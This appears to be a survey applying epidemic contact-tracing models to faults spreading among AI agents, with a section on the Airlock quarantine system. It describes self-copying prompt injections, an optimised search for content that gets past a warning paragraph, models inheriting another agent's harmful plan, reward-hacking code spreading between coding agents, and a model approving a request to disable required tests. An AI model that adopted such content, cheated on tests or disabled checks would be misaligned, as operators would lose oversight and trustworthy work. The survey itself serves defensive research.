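| Kryven and Stegehuis | Transmission probability | Outbreaks are smaller or absent | Infectors | Depends on the transmission probability |

We can use the equations of Rizi and colleagues to check how much this choice matters. At p = 0.5, part of the advantage of cliques came from slower spread. We can remove that part by raising p in each clustered network until an untraced case produces 2.5 others, as it does on the tree. This serves a similar purpose to matching on prevalence.

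| Clique size | p needed for 2.5 new cases per case | Contacts tracers must catch | Contacts tracers must catch if p stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tree-like) | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 58% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 58% | 42% |

Almost all of the advantage disappears. The remaining two points come from holding healthy contacts in quarantine. If tracers released those contacts at once, they would have to catch about 60 per cent of contacts in every network. House and Keeling's tracers never hold healthy people. Their model lacks the two main advantages of cliques, so whether clustering helps or weakens tracing depends on the clumping of infected people and the speed of reinfection, which have opposite effects.

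Cliques still do slightly better in this calculation after the networks are matched, so matching alone does not make clustering harmful. For clustering to weaken tracing, as House and Keeling found, tracing must also be highly successful and the effect must be measured at the right moment.

The effect of adding contacts depends just as much on whether R₀ or the transmission rate across each link is held fixed. In the formula of de Meijere and colleagues, doubling everyone's contacts from six to twelve lowers the required tracing rate from 6.3 to 5.7 if R₀ stays at 2.5. If the transmission rate across each link stays the same instead, R₀ rises to 6.25 and the required tracing rate rises to about 42.

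Which network structure makes tracing work better can depend on outbreak size, even when the networks being compared have equally large outbreaks without tracing. Kiss, Green and Kao (2007), in *The effect of network mixing patterns on epidemic dynamics*, compared networks in which well-connected people mostly meet each other with networks in which they mostly meet people with few contacts. With transmission rates that infected about 73 per cent of people on both kinds of network without tracing, tracing worked better on the first kind when the tracing probability was below about 0.61, and better on the second kind above that. At a lower transmission rate that infected about 22.5 per cent on both, tracing always worked better on the second kind.

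For agents, the right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing how to arrange its agents would run the same language model and face the same attacks under either arrangement. Holding p fixed is then reasonable, provided that the arrangement does not change how readily agents adopt what they read, and the relevant figure is the fall from 60 to 42 per cent. An operator who has already measured how fast a fault is spreading, and wants to know how much tracing will stop it, should hold the reproduction number fixed. The difference between a tree and cliques of four is then only about two percentage points.

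## Quarantining a whole group when one member is detected

In the models so far, tracers looked for each contact separately, so they could quarantine one member of a clique and miss another. A blunter rule is to quarantine all of a case's contacts as soon as the case is detected. Valdez, Vassallo and Braunstein (2023) studied this rule in *Epidemic control in networks with cliques*, using networks like those of Rizi and colleagues, where everyone belongs to several cliques.

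### One detection closes the clique

In each time step, health services detect each infected person with probability f, isolate that person and quarantine all of their contacts, infected or healthy. Infected people who are not isolated or quarantined then infect each healthy contact with probability p, and recover. Healthy people who enter quarantine never leave. Because detection comes first, every newly infected person could be detected before infecting anyone.

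Suppose every contact transmits (p = 1). A case that enters a clique of c people infects the other c − 1. If health services detect any of them, the whole clique goes into quarantine, so the infection gets out only if all c − 1 escape detection. Each then carries it into n_c − 1 other cliques. One infected clique therefore produces, on average,

(n_c − 1)(c − 1)(1 − f)^(c − 1)

new ones. Setting this to 1 gives the critical detection probability:

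critical f = 1 − [1/((n_c − 1)(c − 1))]^(1/(c − 1))

With six contacts per person, health services have to detect 80 per cent of cases if the contacts are single links, 50 per cent if they form triangles and 31 per cent if they form cliques of four. In the model of Rizi and colleagues, tracers had to catch 80, 75 and 67 per cent of contacts respectively at p = 1. Larger cliques help far more when the whole group is quarantined, because each new case in the clique is another chance to find all the others.

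Valdez and colleagues calculated the critical value at p = 1 for four networks:

| Clique size | Cliques per person | Critical f |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.293 |
| Varies, average 7 | Varies, average 3 | 0.369 |
| Varies from 2 to 100, average 12.4 | Varies, average 3 | 0.226 |

A less infectious disease can be harder to stop. In the network with three cliques of seven per person, the required f rises from 0.339 at p = 1 to a peak of 0.51, near p = 0.3 according to the paper's formula. When only some members of a clique catch the infection, there are fewer cases to detect. A fault that a third of the agents reading it adopt could therefore need better monitoring than one that they all adopt.

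### Why large outbreaks disappear abruptly

As f rises, the chance that a single case starts a large outbreak falls smoothly. For three cliques of seven and p = 1, the equations give a chance of 47 per cent at f = 0.2, 13 per cent at f = 0.3, 3 per cent at f = 0.33 and zero from f = 0.339 onwards. In the simulations, however, the size of large outbreaks fell abruptly, from a substantial share of the population just below the threshold to zero above it. With cliques of two, it fell gradually.

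A small outbreak barely changes the network, so nearly every clique it reaches still has all its members. The reproduction number therefore depends only on f and passes smoothly through 1 as f varies.

As a large outbreak grows, quarantines shrink the remaining cliques. When health services quarantine a healthy person because of a case in one clique, that person also leaves their other cliques, which then have fewer members whose detection could trigger a quarantine. At f = 0.33, an infection entering a full clique of seven escapes detection 9 per cent of the time and produces 0.54 undetected cases on average. In a clique that has shrunk to five, it escapes 20 per cent of the time and produces 0.81, so the smaller clique spreads the infection more even though it has fewer people to infect. This cannot happen on a single link, because removing the one contact leaves nobody to infect.

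Just below the threshold, most outbreaks die out by chance, but one that survives long enough to thin the cliques speeds up and becomes large. Just above the threshold, an outbreak that starts from a single case dies out before it thins the cliques enough to speed up.

Valdez and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, after simulations showed the average clique shrinking over time. *Superexponential growth of epidemics in networks with cliques* (Valdez, 2025) confirmed the jump with equations for a simplified version, in which a fixed share of people have regular tests and every contact transmits. Close to the threshold, the reproduction number rose early in the outbreak, so new cases increased faster than exponentially. A clique can lose its only tested member to a quarantine order from elsewhere, after which nobody notices infections in it. The acceleration appeared only in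 networks with larger cliques.

### Backward bifurcation

Because of the same thinning, a detection rate that stops an outbreak that starts small can fail against one that starts large. With three cliques of seven per person and p = 1, detecting 40 per cent of cases is more than enough to contain a single case. But when Valdez and colleagues infected about 0.25 per cent of the population at the start, the final size of the outbreak jumped. Epidemiologists call this a backward bifurcation. The reproduction number at the start is below 1, yet a large epidemic is still possible if enough people are already infected.

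At f = 0.4, each case produces 0.56 others while the cliques are full. If every clique shrank to five members, each case would produce 1.04. Thousands of starting cases trigger so many quarantines at once that the cliques shrink before the infection has died out.

Releasing healthy people from quarantine doesn't necessarily remove the backward bifurcation. In *Explosive epidemic transitions induced by quarantine fatigue* (Valdez, 2023), healthy people return after one time step, but each person obeys only a limited number of quarantine orders. The backward bifurcation still appeared at p = 1 and f = 0.4, whatever the limit. When people stopped complying after very few orders, detecting more cases could increase the final number of infections, because people used up their willingness to comply sooner.

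If an operator has only tested containment by compromising one agent at a time, they therefore don't know whether it works against a corrupted file that dozens of teams read on the same morning. The 0.25 per cent figure comes from simulations of very large populations, so it doesn't apply to a company with 400 agents, where it would be a single agent.

### Cases that spread before detection

The fatigue model also includes a version in which infected people can infect others before health services have a chance to detect them. Closing the clique then can't stop infections that have already spread outside it. When each person belongs to three cliques of seven and p = 1, the critical f rises from 34 to 92 per cent.

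Valdez concludes from this version that larger groups need better detection. The comparison fixes the number of cliques per person, so people in larger cliques also have more contacts. If everyone has six contacts, the formula gives exactly the same thresholds as the model of Rizi and colleagues at p = 1. Cliques still help, but quarantining the whole group no longer adds the large extra benefit.

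In the software company, stopping the whole coding team contains the fault only if it happens before the planner sends its summary at 10:15. It stops the compromised agents, which are the first worker, the second worker and the reviewer, but it also stops the third worker and the planner, which are not compromised at that point.

In that company, only the planner could have passed the fault out of the team, whereas in these models every member belongs to other cliques. *Household Bubbling Strategies for Epidemic Control and Social Connectivity* (Valdez and Peressutti, 2026) models households in which only working members have outside contacts. If one infection always spreads to the whole household, the epidemic threshold depends on the number of workers and their outside contacts, not directly on household size. By the same reasoning, a team of eight in which one agent communicates with other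 teams could be less dangerous to the rest of the company than a team of four in which every agent does.

### Sideward tracing

Quarantining a group also catches people who neither infected the known case nor were infected by it. Mancastroppa, Guizzo and colleagues (2022), in *Sideward contact tracing and the control of epidemics in large gatherings*, call this sideward tracing. Suppose someone without symptoms infects two people at a meeting, and only one of them falls ill. Forward tracing from the ill person cannot find the other infected person, and backward tracing finds only the person who infected them both. Tracing everyone at the meeting finds the second infected person directly. In the coding team, the second worker and the reviewer both picked up the fault from the first worker's notes, so they are sideward contacts of each other.

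Mancastroppa and colleagues modelled COVID-19 in a population where people repeatedly join temporary gatherings. People isolate when symptoms appear. Tracers then identify some of the gatherings they recently attended, test everyone who was there and isolate those who are infected. The number of contacts per person stays fixed at 14 a day, so larger gatherings are rarer. The researchers measure success by how infectious the disease can be before it spreads widely.

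Backward tracing works best in small groups. A person can have the same 99 contacts through 99 meetings of two people or one gathering of 100. If the transmission probability is 2 per cent and an infected person has a 57 per cent chance of symptoms, a carrier without symptoms infects about two people either way. After the separate meetings, the people who fall ill provide an average of 1.1 leads back to the carrier. After the gathering, they all lead to the same event, and there is a 68 per cent chance of at least one lead.

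Sideward tracing works best in large groups. It finds nobody in a meeting of two, but in a gathering of 100, one person with symptoms can reveal everyone else who caught the infection there. Backward tracing weakens as gatherings grow, but at first the gain from sideward tracing is larger than this loss. Once a gathering is so large that somebody will almost certainly develop symptoms, sideward tracing improves little with further growth, while backward tracing keeps weakening. Overall effectiveness therefore rises with group size and then falls.

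The peak came at about 100 people when gatherings were all the same size or varied moderately. When sizes varied widely, it came at an average size of about 10, because a few very large gatherings caused most of the spread. A higher share of infections without symptoms favours larger groups, as does a low transmission probability, which matters for agents. The sum of the backward and sideward tracing rates from the equations also peaks near 100 when the transmission probability is 2 per cent, but at 50 per cent it peaks at groups of five or six.

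Mancastroppa and colleagues modelled this with real group sizes, using records from 713 Wi-Fi access points at the University of Parma between December 2020 and May 2021. They counted people as a gathering if they stayed connected to the same point for at least 15 minutes. In the model, with the university partly open, tracing every gathering of nine or more could contain a variant with a basic reproduction number of 4.5. These were only 6.2 per cent of all gatherings. Matching the effect of closing the university required tracing every gathering of six or more, or 16.1 per cent. Tracers who concentrated on small gatherings instead had to trace almost all of them.

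The group sizes were real, but the infections and tracing were simulated. Backward tracing contributed more than sideward tracing in this case because restrictions kept gatherings below about 60 people.

### What sideward tracing achieves by itself

Zhang and Favero (2025), in *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups*, left out forward and backward tracing to isolate the effect of sideward tracing. Sideward tracing makes the mathematics harder because when health services diagnose one person, tracers may also remove others infected at the same event, so the times at which these people stop spreading the infection are not independent. Zhang and Favero solved this by treating everyone infected at one event as a single unit and counting how many new units each produces.

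A unit with more infected people spreads the infection faster, but it also loses its next member sooner. These effects cancel out, so a unit of any size produces the same expected number of new units between one removal and the next. Tracing reduces spread by removing several people at once, which leaves fewer of these intervals. If half of infected people would recover undiagnosed without tracing, and tracing never misses anyone, the formula gives a reduction in onward spread of 25 per cent for two people infected together, 53 per cent for four and 75 per cent for eight.

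This doesn't make large events safer. Zhang and Favero also compared event sizes while keeping events equally frequent, assuming that the chance of infecting each person is 2 divided by the group size. Perfect sideward tracing lowers the reproduction number from 3 to 2.2 for events of exactly five people, and from 14.3 to 9.3 for events of 20. The proportional reduction is greater for the larger events, but the outbreak is much further from control.

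### Counting the healthy members held

Suppose a monitor detects the agent that brought a fault into its group, and the operator stops the whole group. The table shows how many other compromised agents and how many healthy agents this stops, on average. In the first case, every other member has a 25 per cent chance of having adopted the fault. In the second, the chance is 2 divided by the group size, as it might be if each agent relied on only a few teammates.

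| Group size | Cases found at 25% | Healthy held at 25% | Cases found at 2/size | Healthy held at 2/size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 1.9 | 13.1 |

If each other member of the group has a 25 per cent chance of being compromised, the operator holds an average of three healthy agents for every compromised one found, whatever the group size. If that chance falls as groups grow, the number of healthy agents held for each compromised one rises from one to three and then to seven, and stopping a group of 16 finds hardly more compromised agents than stopping a group of eight. None of these models includes the value of the work a stopped team would have done, which the operator of a system such as Airlock has to consider.

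Tracers in both sideward models avoid this problem by testing everyone and isolating only those who are infected. An operator could do the same if checking an agent were fast and reliable.

The rule that Valdez and colleagues studied is more wasteful than it appears in the table, because it quarantines a detected person's contacts in every clique. If each person belongs to three cliques of seven, the rule quarantines 18 contacts, including 12 in cliques that the detected person has not yet had a chance to infect. Quarantining those 12 does not lower the critical f, and it takes members out of the other cliques they belong to. An operator with message records could avoid this by checking which team the fault came through and whether the detected agent had since written to any other team.

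## How corrupted content spreads between agents

The epidemic models take the transmission probability p as given. For agents, p is the probability that a compromised agent passes the content on and the agent that reads it adopts it. Measured rates range from almost zero to almost one, depending on the agent's model, the content and how it arrives. With six contacts per agent and no tracing, the tree formula predicts an outbreak only if p is above 0.2. Some corrupted content would therefore die out without tracing, while some would reach nearly every reader.

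### The first experiments

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing a self-copying injection, but later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, never saw the document. The attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often when agents could read only part of the message history than when they could read all of it, because the injection stopped spreading if any one agent failed to pass it on. Under the same restriction, injections that did not copy themselves rarely got beyond the second agent.

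GPT-3.5 withstood more of these attacks than GPT-4o, but largely by accident. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored it, whereas GPT-3.5 often tried to comply but garbled the text or made an error. Once compromised, GPT-4o, the stronger model, passed on the attack more reliably.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The injection reached everyone in an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and just under 11 turns in the town of 50. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so a town of 50 needs at least six turns. The injection spread this fast only when the agents' memory systems ranked it as important. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, and when the injection wasn't ranked highly, the number of compromised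 agents soon fell to zero.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) put seven agents in charge of a simulated chemistry laboratory and sent a malicious instruction to one of them. They used five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided the dangerous outcome in 76.7 per cent of runs on average, but in only 50 per cent with GPT-4o mini. The best defence raised the average to 90 per cent by giving every agent a false memory of refusing a malicious request and warning the other agents. With some models, defences also made agents more likely to refuse harmless but unusual requests.

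These percentages can't be converted into a value of p. A run could end safely because the agents refused the instruction, or because it never reached the agent that controlled the laboratory robot.

### Self-spreading ideas among six coding agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used newer models to study ideas that lead an agent to persuade others, from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Six coding agents shared a project and took tasks from a queue. One agent started with the idea and could only send direct messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

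At the end, the experimenters warned the other five agents that their contexts were about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write in their memory files. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. This is a strict test of adoption, because an agent that discussed whales for most of the session but recorded only its coding work would count as uninfected.

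The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A milder idea, that AI systems deserve moral consideration, spread among agents running each of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not write it into memory.

Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In the first version, the first agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which then had to persuade the remaining four. Adoption was low in the second version because the idea usually stopped at the intermediary. However, the ideas had been optimised for the first version, so one optimised for the second might have spread further.

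### Transmission from hop to hop

To follow content through longer chains of agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues connected agents in pairs for sessions of ten turns each. After each session they wiped the agents' contexts, so content could survive only in an agent's files. They then paired the newly compromised agents with fresh ones, for up to ten hops. When content asked agents to carry out an action, such as running an install script, the researchers recorded why each attempt succeeded or failed.

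| Where the sender held the content | Reader compromised | Sender did not pass it on | Reader did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, instructed by the experimenters | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, in a file loaded into its system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Among the later agents, 88 per cent held the content in the file that loads automatically, so the average transmission probability after the first hop was about 50 per cent, and it stayed roughly constant over further hops. Most of the worked examples above use this value for p.

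The rate fell from 61 to 50 per cent because senders more often failed to pass the content on. When they did pass it on, readers adopted it 62 per cent of the time from the first agent and 71 per cent of the time from later agents with the content in their system prompt. In a variant where agents had coding tasks, the content spread less, mainly because compromised agents focused on their project files and did not pass the content on.

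The 50 per cent rate is high partly because the researchers measured it on content selected for spreading well. They used an automated search that repeatedly rewrote the content and kept the versions that spread best. Susceptibility to the same content also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro highly resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

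Ideas without an exact wording tended to change as they spread. One message began as an argument for American technological dominance and ended up as a note about the operating system the agents ran on. Infection rates held up even as the original belief faded. A tracer who searched for the original wording would lose track of such a message after a few hops, but a provenance graph would still show which agents had read which messages.

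### A warning paragraph

The simplest defence was a paragraph in each agent's standing instructions that warned it about ideas that include a request to pass them on, and told it not to comply. With this warning, the action content stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then reran their search, this time for content that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, all tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, nothing had spread beyond one hop.

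The warning worked so well because all the successful content contained an explicit instruction to spread it, which agents could recognise. The software company's package spread through ordinary notes and summaries with no such instruction, so the same warning might not have stopped it.

Outside the laboratory, the researchers looked for self-spreading content on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found around 2,000 that tried to get other agents to spread something. A handful of accounts produced most of the copies. A few other agents reposted the content, but in nearly every case the activity died down when the main accounts stopped. The content's reproduction number was below 1.

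### Inheriting another agent's unfinished work

Content can also reach an agent as unfinished work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios such as releasing software or handling medical messages. In each scenario, an agent can inspect the case, take a prohibited action or resolve the case safely.

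Each model was tested on every scenario in three forms. In the first, it had a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request to do something prohibited. In the third, it inherited the work record of another agent that had accepted the same request and was about to carry out the prohibited action, and the only new instruction was "Continue". A protected log recorded what the model did.

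| Model | Harm on normal task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inheriting the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A third-party service offering GPT-5.5 accepted the record only in a different format. GPT-5.5 caused harm in none of the normal tasks, 21 per cent of the direct requests and 53 per cent of the inherited cases.

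GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out four fifths of the direct requests, but completed more than half of the same actions when another agent had started them. An operator who replaces a compromised agent and gives its unfinished work to a new one could recreate this situation.

Wu and colleagues also cut the records short to see what made them dangerous. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm when given a quarter, half or three quarters of the record, but in those runs it either ran out of time or left the case unresolved. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in six of 60 shortened cases, and in all six the record ended with a complete tool call. None of the 38 records that ended partway through ordinary text or reasoning led to harm. A ready-made tool call may therefore be more persuasive than a long explanation, but the researchers did not vary the two independently.

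The benchmark measures whether the recipient adopts a plan, but it doesn't show the plan spreading from agent to agent. The experimenters generated the record with a modified model and placed it directly in the recipient's history, so no agent chose to send it. The test ended once the recipient had acted, so it didn't show whether the recipient would have passed the plan to a third agent. A separate audit in the same paper found possible channels between supposedly isolated test runs, but the audit involved no agents.

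Wu and colleagues set out what an outbreak would require. If a compromised agent hands work to d others before someone corrects or stops it, and each adopts the plan with probability q, then

R₀ = d × q

With q between 0.40 and 0.95, each compromised agent would have to make between 1.05 and 2.5 handoffs for the plan to keep spreading. The experiment did not measure d, and its figures are only a rough guide to q because they count harmful actions, not harmful messages. The normal-task results are also uncertain because each model attempted each scenario only once. Zero harmful outcomes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 per cent.

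### Cheating that spreads through shared code

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, followed cheating from one agent to the next. They trained small models until they learned to pass automated tests without solving the problem, then gave the resulting code as examples to agents running 14 other models. These agents worked on different problems, and their code counted as cheating if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

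The table shows how often five of the models cheated, depending on how many examples they received.

| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A second source model used a trick that looked less like ordinary code, and no model copied it more than 28 per cent of the time. Looking only at first attempts could also be misleading, because GPT-5.5 sometimes cheated when revising code that had failed the tests. It did so in about 15 per cent of those cases after seeing three examples and 25 per cent after seeing ten.

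Next, Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent learned only from the previous agent's code that passed the tests. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced cheating. On problems that a model usually failed to solve honestly, cheating often persisted after its original source was gone. In one set of chains running Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating became more common, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

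A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose a small share x of the shared solutions are cheats and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing one, and u the chance that it passes the tests honestly when it sees none. Among the solutions it passes on, the share of cheats is about kxθ/u, so in each step the share changes by a factor of

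R = kθ/u

With five examples and θ = 0.1, this factor is 0.6 on problems that agents solve 80 per cent of the time, so the cheat disappears. On problems they solve 30 per cent of the time, the factor is 1.7 and the same cheat spreads.

Healthy agents help to suppress this kind of fault, which they don't do in the epidemic models. When Hu and colleagues had another agent combine four coders' solutions, it almost never submitted a cheat if one of the clean coders had also passed the tests. Quarantining healthy teammates could therefore backfire, because it would remove the honest solutions that compete with the cheats.

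### Errors that become a consensus

A plausible mistake can spread even more easily than an instruction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an outdated notice about a data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six common frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each team. In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth an average of 89 per cent did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

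Later steps built on the mistake, so waiting longer to correct it meant undoing more work. In one test, the team had produced an average of one corrupted round of work when the experimenters intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6.

In teams where a manager coordinates the workers, how far the error spread depended heavily on which agent received it first. The whole team adopted the error if the manager received it first, but if a worker did, the infection rate was only 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A bridge agent that is the only route between two teams may be similarly important.

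The notice in these tests was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which gave it unusual authority. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it seldom affected the final product. Presenting the claim as official guidance or a security matter raised the success rate to between 77 and 100 per cent in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, CrewAI, the rate was between 31 and 52 per cent, although another framework with the same star-shaped arrangement reached almost 100 per cent.

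The researchers also tested a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them and blocks those it finds false. When agents only reviewed their own output, 32 per cent of runs ended without the error in the final product. The filter raised this to between 89 and 94 per cent but added 50 to 114 seconds to each task. A version that could detect false claims but not block them protected only 3 per cent of runs.

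### Estimates for individual links

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They then estimated β, the chance that one compromised contact passes on the codeword in one round, assuming that each contact acts independently. An agent with m compromised contacts would then repeat the codeword with probability

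1 − (1 − β)^m

| Arrangement | Estimated β | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 92% |
| Star with a central agent | 0.67 | 100% |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 0.37 | 98% |

When all agents are connected, each link transmits the codeword 37 per cent of the time, so an agent whose four teammates all repeat it has an 84 per cent chance of repeating it in the next round. These estimates describe copying, not belief, because the codeword had no bearing on the task.

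The chain also shows a limit of epidemic thresholds. Xie and colleagues derive a condition for early growth that depends on the leading eigenvalue of the contact network. For a one-way chain, this eigenvalue is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached nearly every agent. A threshold indicates whether a fault would keep growing in a large network, but in a team of five, the fault can reach every agent without sustained growth.

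### Does repetition make agents more likely to adopt?

Reinforcement by several teammates would offset the protection that repeated tracing gives in the model of Rizi and colleagues.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In one software task, Claude Opus 5.5 approved a teammate's request to disable a required test in 22 per cent of runs. When four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request, it approved in 43 to 48 per cent.

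Repetition therefore roughly doubled the approval rate, but independent exposures would have raised it more. If each of four teammates had an independent 22 per cent chance of persuading the model, at least one would have succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Each supporter added less than the first requester, and going from four to sixteen made little difference.

Reinforcement would cancel out the benefit of repeated tracing only if later exposures were much more persuasive than the first. At α = 0.55, a second exposure would have to be about 2.2 times as persuasive, and there is no sign of that in this experiment. The experiment does point to a different problem, which is that the model could read all of the teammates' messages together, as an agent might when it opens a shared notes file. Tracers would then have no chance to act between exposures.

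Hu and colleagues found that more examples of cheating sharply increased adoption in Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 but barely affected Claude Opus 5. All the examples came from one agent, so the results show the effect of repetition but not of agreement between several agents. Xie and colleagues' low estimate of β for a fully connected team is consistent with each extra source having less effect than the last, but that team was also arranged differently from the others, which could explain the low estimate.

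### Agents in teams may check less

A team can also become easier to compromise because its members rely on each other to spot problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely, even though each agent had been safety-trained. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them along. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

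Quarantining whole groups could help less if agents become less careful as their groups grow. In the model of Valdez and colleagues, the detection rate needed falls from 50 per cent in triangles to 31 per cent in cliques of four. If the extra teammate caused actual detection to fall by as much, the larger group would have no advantage.

Models can check thoroughly even in a large team. In the collaborative intelligence benchmark, models also had to look for misconduct in the work logs of sixteen teammates. One model, Argon, wrongly gave the all-clear in 6 per cent of runs, whereas OpenAI's Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time.

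### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies clustering while keeping the number of contacts per agent fixed, so they can't show whether cliques themselves slow the spread of a fault. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an agent in the middle of the chain reads one teammate and an agent in the fully connected team reads four, so contacts and clustering rise together. Papadopoulos and colleagues changed how many others the first agent could reach.

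Six agents in two teams of three would be enough for a first test. In one arrangement, each agent exchanges messages with both of its teammates and one partner in the other team. In the other arrangement, each agent exchanges messages with all three members of the other team and none of its own. Each agent has three contacts in both arrangements, but clustering is one third in the first and zero in the second. Running the same fault through both, with and without quarantine, would separate the effect of cliques on spread from their effect on tracing. The second arrangement still contains loops of four agents, so it isn't tree-like, and a larger network would be needed to approximate the models closely.

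## Airlock: tracing and quarantine in a running agent system

Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues published in November 2026, is the closest counterpart to contact tracing that anyone has built for agents. When a monitor flags a faulty output, Airlock looks up which agents have read it and contains them while unaffected agents keep working. Airlock is designed to prevent corrupted content from causing certain actions outside the system, such as switching on a lamp or posting an announcement, whereas a health service tries to reduce the number of infections. The operator chooses in advance which actions to protect.

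### Recording who read what

Airlock relies on a second program, EdgeCitadel, which runs on every computer in the system. Agents must go through EdgeCitadel to message each other, read shared files or control devices, and they never hold the devices' passwords. An agent that hands out a subtask can pass on only permissions it already has. EdgeCitadel logs every read, write, message and command, and a central coordinator combines the logs from all the computers into a provenance graph.

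The graph has data links, which run from an output to whatever read it; session links, which join turns of a conversation that share a memory; and authority links, which show which agent gave work to which. Taint passes along data and session links, but not along an authority link alone.

Tracing starts from the outputs named in the alert. Any other output or piece of work, v, is tainted if it used something, u, that was already tainted at the time:

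t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here t_taint(u) is when u became tainted, and t_use(u → v) is when v used u. In the software company, this condition clears the agent that last read the notes at 9:50. Without the condition, tracing would reach every agent that had ever read the notes.

Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, EdgeCitadel treats it as having used everything it received. The rule tracks exposure and is, in WHO's terms, a sensitive definition of a contact. Zhan and colleagues saw its effect in a trial in which three commercial coding agents revised a document together. A reviewer received an out-of-date copy three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted.

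Other provenance graphs are narrower in scope or slower to produce. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes one that covers a single agent's run, linking each tool call to the earlier calls that supplied its inputs and counting how many untrusted sources in a row fed into a value. That can reveal a suspicious call, but it doesn't identify other agents that read the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which also looks for hidden influence, where content changes what an agent does without appearing in its output. In a test of 400 scenarios, 92 per cent of the flows it flagged were real, and it found 94 per cent of the real ones. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that such influence can make behaviour unsafe even if the content looks harmless. NeuroTaint would give tracers a more specific definition of a contact, but it analyses logs after a run has finished,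 which is too late for quarantine.

### One corrupted schedule entry

Zhan and colleagues illustrate tracing with a smart-home service run by three agents. At startup, a planner writes a schedule for the devices. An assistant reads it and answers a user request every two seconds on average, and 30 per cent of requests involve switching a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The lamp and the other devices are protected, but the assistant's replies to users are not.

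Suppose one entry in the schedule is wrong. The assistant becomes tainted when it reads the schedule, and every later turn is tainted too because the assistant's turns share a memory. No data or session link leads from the schedule to the automation agent, so that agent stays clean.

In one set of runs, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, 15 of the service's 81 tasks were typically tainted and seven tainted lamp commands had taken effect. Another 13 were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert. The assistant had not yet issued those commands, so an operator could not have stopped them by clearing a queue and would have had to work out that they were coming.

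The table shows what happened after this late alert under different controls, averaged over five runs.

| Control | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers to users | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
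| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
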